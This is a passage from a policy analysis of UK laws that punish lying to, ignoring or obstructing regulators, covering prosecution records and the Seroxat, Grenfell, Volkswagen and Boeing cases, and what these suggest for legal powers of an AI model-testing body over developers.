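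The wording of the false-information offence is also an imperfect fit for tests. Suppose a platform ran Ofcom's test on a milder algorithm than the one its users see. The output would accurately record what that algorithm did, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the company had implied it came from the live system. A court might well accept that argument, but an Act on model testing could make it unnecessary by requiring the developer to state in writing which checkpoint it supplied.

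Under section 104, Ofcom can also appoint an outside expert, called a "skilled person", to report on a company that may be at risk of breaking the rules, or require the company to appoint one. The company pays in either case, and its current and former staff must give the expert reasonable help. A testing body short of specialists might find a similar power useful, but it would need to be able to use it for routine tests as well as for companies already under some suspicion.

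### Ignoring, falsifying, encrypting and destroying

The main offences are in section 109 of the Online Safety Act, in force since 10 January 2024. Failing to comply with an information notice is a crime, and the prosecution does not have to prove intent or any other state of mind. The company has a defence if it was not reasonably practicable to comply on time and it has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. This could cover a company whose servers failed on the day of the deadline and which sent the data once they were working again, but not one that merely thought the demand excessive.

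It is also an offence to give false information in response to a notice, knowing that it is false in a material respect or being reckless about whether it is. The offence does not mention misleading information, so its wording is narrower than that of the competition and financial services versions. Section 102 partly makes up for this by requiring recipients to ensure that the information is accurate in all material respects. Ofcom can enforce that duty with a civil penalty, without proving that anyone knew of the error.

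The encryption offence has no counterpart in the three older Acts. A person commits it by giving Ofcom encrypted material that Ofcom cannot understand, intending to prevent Ofcom from understanding it. It is therefore lawful to send an encrypted file and its key separately, but not to send the file and withhold the key so that Ofcom cannot read it.

The suppression offence covers anyone who suppresses, destroys or alters material that a notice requires, or causes or permits this, intending to keep the material from Ofcom. Suppression includes destroying the means of reproducing information that is not in readable form. This wording would suit AI models well, because a developer could keep a checkpoint file intact but make it useless to a tester by deleting the only copy of its decryption key.

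Unlike section 43 of the Competition Act, this offence does not cover recklessness. A manager who carelessly leaves automatic deletion running has not committed it, though the company may be guilty of failing to comply with the notice. Section 148 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also requires an intention to keep material from the regulator. It adds a defence for a person who proves that the material would have been destroyed even without the notice. That defence would be risky for model testing, because a developer that routinely wiped its test logs every week could keep doing so after being asked for them.

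The offences in section 109 also arise only from a notice given to the company that provides the service. Ofcom can demand information from anyone who appears to have it, but an outside contractor that gives a false answer does not commit the section 109 offence, though it might still be guilty under the Perjury Act. This limit would matter more in model testing, where a cloud company may hold the usage logs and an outside laboratory may have run some of the evaluations. A new Act should apply the false-information offence directly to these outside organisations.

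After a conviction, the court can order the offender to comply with the notice. Without such an order, a company might pay the fine and still withhold the information.

### Material that nobody has asked for yet

Like section 43 of the Competition Act, the document offences in section 109 originally applied only after a demand for the information. Parliament has since made one exception, concerning the deaths of children, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025 brought into force on 30 September 2025. Ofcom can now require a service to retain information about a child's use of it before anyone has decided what an investigation will need. Deleting that information to keep it from an official investigation is an offence under section 109.

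This is close to the notice suggested earlier for test logs, and it shows that breaching such a notice can be made a criminal offence. A testing body could serve one when a developer began training a model, then ask specific questions months later. The developer would have to pay to store a great deal of data, so the notice would need to specify which kinds of record to keep.

The *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* goes further and would require some people to volunteer information. It was not yet law on 26 November 2026, when UK Parliament's page still listed it as a Bill. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), public authorities and officials who thought their acts might be relevant to an inquiry would have to tell it so, and then provide whatever it directed. Failing to comply could be a crime. The Bill is aimed at public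 bodies, so it would bind AISI officials at an inquiry into an AI disaster but would not generally bind a developer.

### Interviews and inspections

Under section 106 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company's current and former officers and employees to attend an interview, but only when it is investigating a possible breach. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence under section 112, and so is knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer. Both are summary offences punishable only by a fine under section 113. Giving the same false answer in a written reply to an information notice carries up to two years in prison, as does intentionally delaying an official who is trying to copy a document.

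This difference is hard to justify, and a model-testing law should not copy it. An engineer's spoken account of how the company got the best performance out of a model may help the testers more than a report edited by lawyers.

The rules for inspections are stricter. Under Schedule 12 to the Online Safety Act, a person can receive up to two years in prison for intentionally obstructing an inspector, failing without reasonable excuse to do what the inspector requires, or knowingly or recklessly giving false information. An employee who refuses to run a demonstration when an inspector requires it in person therefore risks prison, even though the company would risk a fine for ignoring a written demand for the same demonstration. Failing to comply with an audit notice carries a fine, but giving false information or destroying material carries up to two years in prison. Nobody has to give an interview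 during an audit, because the company only has to produce staff who are willing to be interviewed.

Section 120 limits how prosecutors can use compelled answers against the person who gave them. They can use the answers in a prosecution for lying, including one under section 5 of the Perjury Act. For other offences, they can do so only if the person later gives evidence that contradicts the answers and the defence raises the subject. An employee can therefore admit to a breach in an interview with less fear that the admission will be used to convict them of it.

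The data protection regulator gained a similar interview power more recently. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted sections 148A to 148C into the Data Protection Act, and they came into force on 5 February 2026. Section 148C makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in response to an interview notice. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) notes that the regulator can now also demand specific documents, not just information, and can make a company under investigation pay for a report.

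### Civil penalties and crimes

The digital markets part of the 2024 Act, in force since 1 January 2025, punishes much of the same conduct. Under section 87, the CMA can impose a civil penalty on a firm that, without reasonable excuse, fails to comply with an information notice, gives false information, destroys material or obstructs an officer. Section 88 caps the penalty at 1% of worldwide turnover plus 5% of daily turnover while a failure continues, the same limits the Competition Act now sets. Breaching the CMA's rules on how a designated firm must behave carries a penalty of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

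The more serious forms of this conduct are also crimes. Section 93 covers destroying or falsifying information, section 94 giving false or misleading information, and section 95 obstruction. The first two offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness and carry up to two years in prison. Section 92 prevents the CMA from adding a civil penalty after a conviction for the same act. Ignoring a notice is not a crime, which is the clearest difference from the Online Safety Act.

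Data protection law punishes false statements and the destruction of material with fines, not prison. Since 25 May 2018, section 144 of the Data Protection Act has made it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in response to an information notice. Section 148 covers destroying material. If a company ignores a notice, the regulator can impose a civil penalty of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

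| | Online Safety Act | Digital markets powers | Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an information notice | Crime: fine (s.109(1)) | Civil penalty only (s.87) | Civil penalty only (s.155) |
| False written answer | Crime: 2 years (s.109(3)) | Crime: 2 years (s.94), or civil penalty | Crime: fine (s.144) |
| Lying in a compulsory interview | Crime: fine (s.112(3)) | Crime: 2 years (s.94), or civil penalty | Crime: fine (s.148C) |
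| Destroying material after a notice | Crime: 2 years (s.109(5)) | Crime: 2 years (s.93), or civil penalty | Crime: fine (s.148) |
| Maximum civil penalty for a company that ignores a notice | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Until 2025, the CMA could fine a company at most £30,000, or £15,000 a day, for ignoring a demand under the Competition Act. A large technology company would hardly notice a fine of that size, so a testing body would need penalties linked to worldwide turnover. The maximum fine would also need to be at least a fixed sum, however low the company's turnover, as in the Online Safety Act. Some AI developers raise billions from investors before they sell anything, and a cap set only at 1% of turnover would be zero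 for them.

### A manager named to the regulator

Under section 103 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager in its response to an information notice. The manager must be someone who can reasonably be expected to ensure that the company complies. Under section 110, the manager can be guilty of an offence if the company breaks section 109 and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

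The CMA can also have a manager named under the 2024 Act, but that manager faces a civil penalty. Kangs Solicitors, a law firm, says that a designated firm appoints a "nominated officer" to oversee its compliance with a particular requirement, and that the CMA can also fine this officer for failing without reasonable excuse to prevent a breach.

In Ofcom's version, the company names the manager in its response, so section 110 applies to no one if the company never responds. A testing law could easily avoid this weakness. It should require a developer to name the manager before any test is due, perhaps when it tells the testing body that it has started training a frontier model, and to name a replacement if that manager leaves.

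## How often are these offences prosecuted, and with what result?

UK regulators seldom prosecute anyone for lying to them, hiding documents or turning inspectors away. Convictions mostly result in fines that would be very small for a large company, and two of the best-known prosecutions produced no lasting conviction. Civil penalties for similar failures have been much larger, at least for big technology companies.

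### Incomplete figures

Published figures are patchy because regulators tend to announce cases individually and give totals only for all offences combined. The clearest figure is for the suppression offence in the financial services Act. The FCA's 2019 case against a banker was its first prosecution under the Act for destroying documents, according to its announcement, *Konstantin Vishnyak appears at court for destruction of documents offence*.

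It is unclear how often the FCA has prosecuted anyone for giving it false answers. The FCA said in *Freedom of Information* (2020), a reply to a member of the public, that it had prosecuted no companies for a list of white-collar offences between January 2010 and September 2020, but the list left out the offences of misleading the FCA itself. The FCA prosecutes few people for any offence. Another reply, also titled *Freedom of Information*, gives a total of 49 criminal outcomes in the five years to March 2021, including confiscation orders as well as convictions.

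The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) carries out more than 13,000 inspections a year and says that "in rare cases" it may prosecute people who obstruct its inspectors. It is unclear how many such prosecutions there have been, or how many people the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has prosecuted for lying or destroying documents under the Competition Act.

Ministers have not given a figure for prosecutions under the *Online Safety Act 2023* either. In February 2026 a peer asked how many companies the authorities had prosecuted under the Act, and the government's answer a month later listed only fines. The number was probably nil, since ministers wanted to show that the Act was working and would have mentioned a conviction.

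Totals for a whole Act can also be misleading. The Online Safety Act created crimes such as cyberflashing, which are unrelated to Ofcom's demands for information. Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025) records that when an MP asked about prosecutions for those crimes, a minister pointed to the Ministry of Justice's "Outcomes by Offences" data tool. Anyone using the tool to count people who have misled Ofcom would have to exclude crimes like cyberflashing.

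### Refusing, ignoring and obstructing

Most prosecutions that regulators have announced involve open defiance. In January 2026 Birmingham magistrates fined David Lane, a site manager, £3,000 for obstructing HSE inspectors. He had told them his name was James Bond, refused to let them inspect a cottage renovation and threatened them with violence.

Two months earlier, Plymouth magistrates had fined Steven Hendry, a roofer, £400 for ignoring an inspector's request for information. According to HSE, the court also ordered him to supply the information by 1 March 2026. His offence carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. HSM's *Man fined after refusing HSE inspectors entry* reports that a Scottish court fined another man £1,500 for refusing to let inspectors onto a site where they then found two workers stranded on a roof.

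Companies have received small fines too. *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports a £15,000 fine for the company better known as Cambridge Analytica. The company had ignored an order to respond in full to an American academic's request for his personal data. Administrators were already running it and entered the guilty plea on its behalf, so the fine could hardly have changed its behaviour. In July 2018 magistrates fined a small building firm £2,000 for ignoring a demand for information, according to WiredGov's *Company that failed to register with the ICO and failed to comply* (2018). Both prosecutions were under the Data Protection Act 1998. Under its 2018 replacement, ignoring such notices carries only civil penalties, so the ICO could not prosecute companies for ignoring new ones.

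The Pensions Regulator won a heavier sentence against Dominic Chappell, the main owner of the company that bought the department store chain BHS for £1 before it collapsed. The court ordered him to pay a £50,000 fine and £73,900 in costs for failing to hand over information about the sale, according to Pensions Expert. The regulator sent its first demand in March 2016, according to the Evening Times' *Judge throws out BHS pensions appeal by evasive and unbelievable Chappell*, but a judge did not dismiss his appeal until September 2018.

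The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecuted Anna Machkevitch for withholding documents it wanted for a corruption investigation into ENRC, a mining company her father had co-founded. She was not a suspect in that investigation. In January 2020 a judge found that she had unlawfully withheld some of the documents and fined her £800, according to the SFO's *Anna Machkevitch*. The maximum penalty was six months in prison and an unlimited fine. She was the first person the SFO had taken to court for this offence, according to MLex's *In SFO's pursuit of ENRC founder's daughter, conviction meant everything* (2020).

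In September 2024 Southwark Crown Court quashed her conviction after the SFO offered no evidence. Her barristers' chambers, 2 Hare Court (2024), linked this to a High Court judgment of December 2023, which found that the SFO's own wrongdoing was an effective cause of its decision to investigate ENRC. The demand for documents depended on a legitimate investigation, so her lawyers argued that the finding undermined the prosecution. A testing body could face a similar argument if a court later decided that it had ordered a test for an improper reason.

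### Destroying and forging documents

The FCA's first prosecution for destroying documents also failed. The FCA was investigating Konstantin Vishnyak for insider dealing when police arrested him in September 2018. He deleted WhatsApp from his phone before handing it over. The FCA dropped the insider-dealing case but charged him over the deletion.

Vishnyak admitted deleting the app. He said he did it to hide his friendship with one of Britain's most wanted men, according to Bloomberg's *Banker Walks Free From Insider Trading Charge After Deleting WhatsApp*. A jury acquitted him in 2020, and the FCA said in *Konstantin Vishnyak found not guilty of destroying documents* that it was disappointed. Juries do not give reasons, but his explanation fitted the statutory defence of having no intention to conceal.

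An AI developer's employee could offer a similar explanation, such as that they deleted test logs to protect trade secrets. This explanation might be hard to disprove, because the deleted logs could be the best evidence of what the employee had to hide.

The FCA had more success against Taheer Sardar, who gave its investigators a forged document during an interview about an investment scam. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2024, according to the FCA. His is the only prison sentence among the cases described here, and it was for perverting the course of justice, not an offence in the financial services Act. Sardar lied about a suspected fraud, which differs from lying during a routine model test.

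### Civil fines for inaccurate answers and silence

Ofcom has imposed much larger sanctions without alleging a crime. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for providing inaccurate data on how many families used the app's parental controls (SCL, *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875 million for providing inaccurate data on safety controls*, 2024). TikTok blamed a technical problem.

In March 2025 Ofcom fined Fenix, the operator of OnlyFans, £1.05 million. OnlyFans estimates users' ages from their faces and makes further checks on anyone who appears younger than a set age. Fenix twice told Ofcom that this age was 23 when it was 20. Ofcom said in *Investigating OnlyFans' compliance with its duties to protect under-18s from restricted material* (2024) that it had published the wrong figure in a report and that a large, well-resourced company should have checked its answers more carefully. The fine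 would have been £1.5 million if Fenix had not accepted the findings and settled.

Ofcom did not find that either company had lied, and on the published facts a prosecutor would have struggled to prove knowledge or recklessness. Both companies still paid far more than anyone convicted in the cases above. That comparison somewhat overstates the severity of the civil penalties, because most of the convicted defendants were individuals or small firms. Fenix's fine was about a thousandth of its annual revenue, while £50,000 may have been a large sum for Chappell.

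The CMA's civil fines vary widely. In 2019 it fined the guitar maker Fender £25,000, close to the £30,000 maximum at the time, for concealing notebooks from inspectors. That conduct might have supported a criminal charge. In 2021 the CMA fined Facebook £50.5 million, almost all of it for refusing to report fully on whether it was obeying an order during a merger review. The fine could be that large because the cap for breaching that kind of order depended on turnover.

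Ofcom's fines for ignoring information notices under the Online Safety Act have been modest. In May 2026, Ofcom fined the pornography company Youngtek £100,000 for failing to respond and £500,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026). In September, it fined another pornography provider £30,000 for failing to respond and £700,000 for lacking age checks (Ofcom, 2026). A third provider, Kick Online, was fined £30,000 for responding late and £800,000 for lacking age checks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

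In all three cases, the fine for the information failure was a fifth or less of the fine for the breach. A company that expects a truthful answer to expose a serious breach could therefore save money by staying silent, if the regulator has no other way of finding out. Ofcom can visit a pornography site to see whether it has age checks, but a testing body has no similar way to see an undisclosed checkpoint. It would need penalties for silence at least as large as those for the breach that silence might hide.

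Ofcom has also had trouble collecting its fines. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 under the Act, totalling over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a Lords committee. Most of the unpaid fines probably reflect Ofcom's early focus on small overseas services. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they tend to have UK assets that a court can seize. Several leading AI developers have offices in London, so a testing body would probably collect more of its fines than Ofcom has so far.

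### Why regulators prefer to fine

Ofcom could fine TikTok simply because its figures were wrong, whereas a prosecutor would have had to prove knowledge or recklessness to the criminal standard. Under section 201 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the prosecution must also disprove a defence beyond reasonable doubt once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise it.

Prosecutions also cost a lot compared with the fines they produce. Hendry had to pay £3,852 in costs on top of his £400 fine, and Lane's costs of £6,450 were more than twice his fine. Courts usually make convicted defendants pay towards the prosecution's costs, but a regulator that loses has to pay its own, so budgets may affect how many cases regulators bring. HSE's budget in 2023/24 was about 5% lower than in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation, according to The Chemical Engineer's *UK safety regulator responds in full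 to fewer than a quarter*, and its prosecutions of all kinds have fallen by about half since 2017/18, when it brought 521.

Civil cases can take as long as prosecutions. Ofcom fined TikTok about seven months after opening its investigation, and took almost 11 months to fine Fenix. Machkevitch's prosecution took about seven months to reach a conviction, and magistrates convicted Lane 11 months after he first turned inspectors away. The civil route saves more time compared with a prosecution that the defendant keeps contesting, as Chappell did, because a company that settles has few reasons left to appeal. None of these cases would have been quick enough to affect a model due for release within weeks.

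The Online Safety Act makes prosecution slower still. Under section 199, nobody can prosecute a company for ignoring an information notice until Ofcom has made a provisional finding and issued a final decision ordering the company to comply, and the deadline in that decision has passed. By then Ofcom would have done almost all the work needed for a fine, and if it has already fined the company for the same failure, nobody can prosecute.

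When Ofcom fines a company under the Act for an information offence, the fine also protects the company's named senior manager from prosecution for failing to prevent that offence. Ofcom may be content with that outcome when a company has made a mistake. But the protection would remain even if evidence emerged a year later that the manager had ignored warnings about the notice.

### Reading a low count

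Few prosecutions could mean that the threat of punishment works. Ofcom's experience offers some support for this. By 18 November 2025 it had issued 232 final information notices under section 100 and had found three providers in breach for failing to respond or to supply what it asked for, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025). It was still considering six more. It had also sent 12 notices requiring services to preserve data after a child's death, and had found no failures to comply.

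Most recipients therefore seem to answer, but the figures cannot show how much the criminal offences contributed to this. The companies also faced large fines, and many would have answered anyway to stay on good terms with their regulator.

They show even less about lying, because a false answer is harder for Ofcom to detect than an ignored notice. TikTok told Ofcom that its data was wrong nearly three months after supplying it, according to Stephenson Harwood. Fenix also reported its own error, which had lasted for more than 16 months and gone uncorrected when Ofcom requested the same information a second time. Ofcom might never have found out if these companies had kept quiet, as a company that had lied on purpose would have every reason to do.

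The prosecutions are also biased towards misconduct that is easy to see. Lane, Hendry and Chappell defied their regulators more or less openly. Vishnyak and Sardar tried to conceal or invent something, but both came to the FCA's attention during investigations into suspected financial crime, when it was already looking for deception. A testing body would seldom be doing so already.

Regulators' reluctance to prosecute also explains part of the low count. HSE says it reserves prosecution for rare cases, and Ofcom has repeatedly chosen fines where the Act also created an offence. The offences can still deter, since an employee deciding whether to falsify a result may fear prison. But that fear will probably fade if people in the industry come to believe regulators never prosecute.

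A testing body could go years without a prosecution even if it detected every breach, because there are few frontier developers. If it sent them 50 information notices a year and they failed to answer at the rate Ofcom had confirmed by November 2025, it would see a failure about once every 18 months, and most of those would probably end in a fine rather than a prosecution. To find out whether developers were telling the truth, it would do better to check a sample of their answers against internal records than to count convictions.

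## What happened when manufacturers misled earlier testing bodies?

Outside assessors of medicines, building materials, cars and aircraft also depend on test results held by the manufacturer. In each of the four cases below, a regulator, a public inquiry or prosecutors accused a manufacturer of withholding or distorting information the assessors needed. American prosecutors won large payments from three of the companies and a seven-year prison sentence for one manager. By early December 2026, no UK court had convicted anyone in any of the four cases.

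### GlaxoSmithKline and Seroxat

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant Seroxat, known in the United States as Paxil. The UK product information did not recommend it for children, because nobody had established that it was safe or effective for them. Doctors could still prescribe it to children, and about 7,000 under-18s were taking it in 2003, according to the legal blog Head of Legal.

GSK's trials in children showed that Seroxat did not work against their depression and increased their risk of suicidal behaviour. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) learned of the risk in 2003 and immediately warned doctors. The MHRA believed that GSK had known since 1998 that the drug was ineffective in children. GSK denied reporting the data late and maintained that it had "acted properly and responsibly" (GSK, 2008).

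The MHRA's criminal investigation took four and a half years, according to *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (Jackson, 2009). In March 2008 the public health minister, Dawn Primarolo, told Parliament that prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of a conviction. She blamed weaknesses in the EU law on what companies had to tell regulators (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2008).

Each drug company had to employ a specialist to keep the regulator informed. Under the relevant offence, that specialist committed a crime by failing to provide information on a drug's benefits and risks that EU law required. The MHRA's lawyers thought the duty might cover only "normal conditions of use", meaning use within the drug's licence. Trials in children fell outside the licence, so GSK arguably had no duty to report them, even though thousands of children were taking the drug.

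Head of Legal found this reading far too cautious. EU law also required companies to report any other information relevant to benefits and risks, and the MHRA could surely have withdrawn a drug that was killing patients outside its licence. This may well be the better interpretation, but courts tend to resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in the defendant's favour, so even prosecutors who agreed with it had reason to worry.

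The investigators also failed to interview GSK's staff. All the potential interviewees had declined to attend, the MHRA explained in a reply published by the campaigner Fiddaman (2008) in *from the MHRA. Obtained under the Freedom of Information Act*. The MHRA could have arrested the individual suspects, but their solicitors had made clear that they would not answer questions. A testing body would therefore do better to question engineers during routine testing, under a duty to answer, than to wait until it suspected a crime and the engineers had a right to silence.

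Ministers changed the law within nine months. *The Medicines for Human Use (Marketing Authorisations Etc.) Amendment Regulations 2008* required companies to report information from use outside the licence, including clinical trials. The official note described this as "clarifying" the reporting duty, which suggests that the government thought the duty already existed but was badly worded.

The current duty is much harder to misread. Regulation 75, in *Obligations of holder of marketing authorisation*, requires a company to report the "positive and negative results" of trials in all populations, whether or not the licence covers them. The company must do so as soon as reasonably practicable, without waiting to be asked.

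As it stood in January 2022, regulation 95 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) also made it an offence for an applicant to leave out any information relevant to a drug's safety, quality or efficacy, with a maximum sentence of two years. The prosecution did not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, but the applicant had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. None of the information offences in the health and safety, competition or financial services Acts is this strict.

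GSK did face criminal charges in the United States, though mostly for different conduct. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to selling Paxil with false and misleading labelling about its use by under-18s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. It was also charged with failing to report safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug, to the US medicines regulator, and agreed to pay about $243 million for that offence as part of the $3 billion settlement.

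US prosecutors had less success against an individual. They charged Lauren Stevens, a GSK lawyer, with obstructing the regulator and giving it false answers about how the company promoted another antidepressant. In May 2011 the judge acquitted her without sending the case to the jury, because the evidence showed she had relied in good faith on other lawyers' advice. Several lawyers would probably also review a developer's written answers to a testing body.

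### The cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, attributed the tower's combustible cladding partly to "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold such products. According to the inquiry, the companies used "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes" (NZ Herald).

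Arconic's French subsidiary made the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower. In fire tests in France in 2004, the panels performed far worse when folded into hanging trays, called cassettes, than when riveted flat. Arconic withheld the cassette result from the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, whose 2008 certificate covered both forms. The builders at Grenfell used cassettes. Arconic's subsidiary denies that it concealed information from any certification body or misled the public.

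Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. The product failed its first large-scale fire test in early 2014. It passed a second in May 2014 after Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, but Celotex did not mention the boards in its marketing. The Building Research Establishment, a formerly state-owned company, ran the tests, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found it "complicit" in Celotex's strategy.

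Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation at Grenfell, relied on a 2005 test of its product for years after changing how it made the product. Later versions failed badly in similar tests. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 test report until October 2020. It has acknowledged serious past failings but denies that they caused the fire.

The manufacturers were paying customers of the organisations that they misled or, in Celotex's case, worked with. Neither the Board nor the Building Research Establishment was a regulator with a legal power to demand information, so offences of lying to a regulator did not apply. Fraud is a more suitable charge here than it would be for a lie to AISI, because a manufacturer seeks a favourable test report or certificate to sell its product. The prosecution would still have to show which individuals acted dishonestly.

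Three current or former Arconic employees who could have explained the company's decisions refused to give evidence to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. They lived abroad and cited a 1968 French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information for use in foreign proceedings. The inquiry could not compel witnesses outside the UK. The president of Arconic's French subsidiary also resisted at first, but answered questions in 2021. The inquiry's report has a chapter on evidential matters concerning Arconic.

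The inquiry based its findings about Arconic largely on documents. In one 2010 email, an Arconic technical manager told colleagues to keep the cassette's failure to meet a fire standard "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". Messages like this can matter more than interviews if the company has kept them and investigators can obtain them. But many of an AI developer's messages would be on servers abroad.

The police gave their files to prosecutors in September 2026, more than nine years after the fire. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* lists possible offences including corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. The files cover organisations including the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Prosecutors have promised charging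 decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027, which is 13 years after Celotex's second test.

The inquiry contributed to the delay because detectives wanted to consider its final report before completing their files. It also limited the evidence prosecutors could use. To encourage witnesses to speak freely, the Attorney General promised in 2020 that their own oral evidence to the inquiry would not be used to prosecute them.

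The inquiry recommended that manufacturers seeking a certificate be required to give a new construction regulator the product's full testing history and tell it about anything else that might affect performance. These duties would have covered the results that Arconic left out and Celotex's failed first test, and would have made Kingspan's change to its product much harder to hide.

The Building Safety Act 2022 had already given ministers wide powers to regulate construction products, most of which the existing rules did not cover. It also allowed people to sue cladding manufacturers over misleading statements made up to 30 years earlier. In February 2025 the government said it would act on all the inquiry's recommendations, and published proposals to regulate the remaining products and strengthen penalties.

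### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel movement. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the boot. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year in its dealings with US regulators, and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models, a threat that worked far faster than any prosecution could have.

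US law already required manufacturers to disclose any device that altered a car's emission controls, so Volkswagen could not plausibly argue that the duty was unclear. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. According to the facts the company accepted, the obstruction charge arose because about 40 employees deleted thousands of files after a company lawyer warned staff that they would soon have to preserve documents.

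Oliver Schmidt, a German manager, ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan and helped to mislead regulators about the discrepancy. He returned to Germany in 2015, but the FBI arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 during a holiday in Florida. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to breaching the Clean Air Act. In December 2017, a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him $400,000.

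Most of the other managers charged in the United States stayed in Germany, which does not generally extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU. US authorities were able to arrest Schmidt only because he went there on holiday. German prosecutors pursued their own cases, but it took until May 2025 for a court in Braunschweig to convict four former managers and engineers of fraud. It sent two to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences.

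Britain had about 1.2 million of the affected cars but prosecuted nobody. Under the EU system at the time, one country's approval of a car was valid in the others, and most of the people who designed the software were in Germany. British owners sued instead. The High Court ruled in 2020 that the software was an unlawful defeat device, and Volkswagen settled with about 91,000 claimants for £193 million in 2022, without admitting liability.

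As with Seroxat, ministers changed the law for future cases. Regulations that took effect in July 2018 made it an offence to market a new vehicle with a defeat device, and ministers announced fines of up to £50,000 per vehicle. Because the offence concerns the product, a prosecutor does not have to identify a particular lie told to an official.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing case centred on a few conversations about MCAS, software that could push the nose of the 737 MAX down without the pilot's command. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to decide how much training pilots needed before flying the new aircraft. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator sessions, and had promised one airline, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they proved necessary.

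Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, told the FAA group that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed conditions. Boeing's engineers later extended it to lower speeds. In November 2016 Forkner noticed the change while using a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to prosecutors, he never corrected what he had told the group, and its training report did not mention MCAS. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

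In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed to postpone the case while the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The agreement attributed the misconduct to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it.

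Prosecutors charged only one of the two, Forkner. By his trial in March 2022, he faced only charges of defrauding airlines by misleading the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him within hours.

The United States has a general offence of lying to a federal agency, which, unlike section 5 of the Perjury Act, applies even if the agency had no legal right to an answer. Prosecutors did not use it against Forkner, possibly because he seems to have believed his original statement when he made it. The more serious allegation was that he failed to correct it. An Act on AI testing could require developers to update an earlier answer once they learn it is no longer true.

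The case against Boeing took much longer. In 2024 prosecutors said the company had broken the 2021 agreement, and it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors and Boeing made a new agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that did not include a guilty plea. The same judge dismissed the charge that November, writing that he disagreed with dropping it but had no power to prevent it.

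### Clear duties, individual blame and delay

The clearest lesson is that an explicit duty to disclose may not prevent dishonesty, but it makes dishonesty much easier to punish. Prosecutors abandoned the Seroxat case because they were unsure what GSK had to report, whereas Volkswagen had broken an explicit rule. This is a further reason to give AI developers a clear list of what they must disclose, including unfavourable results.

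Cases against individuals have had weaker results. Schmidt and James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty, and Liang was sentenced to 40 months in prison. Stevens and Forkner contested similar accusations in American courts and won. Both had dealt directly with the regulator, which made them easy to identify, but each could point to colleagues who had advised them or left them uninformed. If the law mainly targeted whoever speaks to the testing body, senior staff could protect themselves by telling that person as little as possible.

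These cases were even slower than the UK regulators' prosecutions. Schmidt's sentence, one of the quicker results, came about 27 months after Volkswagen's confession. To deal with a lie about a model awaiting release, a testing body would need other powers, such as the power to order a delay.

The four cases also suggest how misconduct comes to light. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen, and much of the evidence against Boeing and the Grenfell manufacturers emerged only after people had died. Officials did not first uncover any of the deceptions by checking company paperwork. Like the regulators' prosecutions, though, these cases include only misconduct that somebody eventually noticed.

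### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

Most of these manufacturers needed an approval or certificate to sell their product as they wished. As long as AISI's tests are voluntary, a developer has less to gain from cheating on them.

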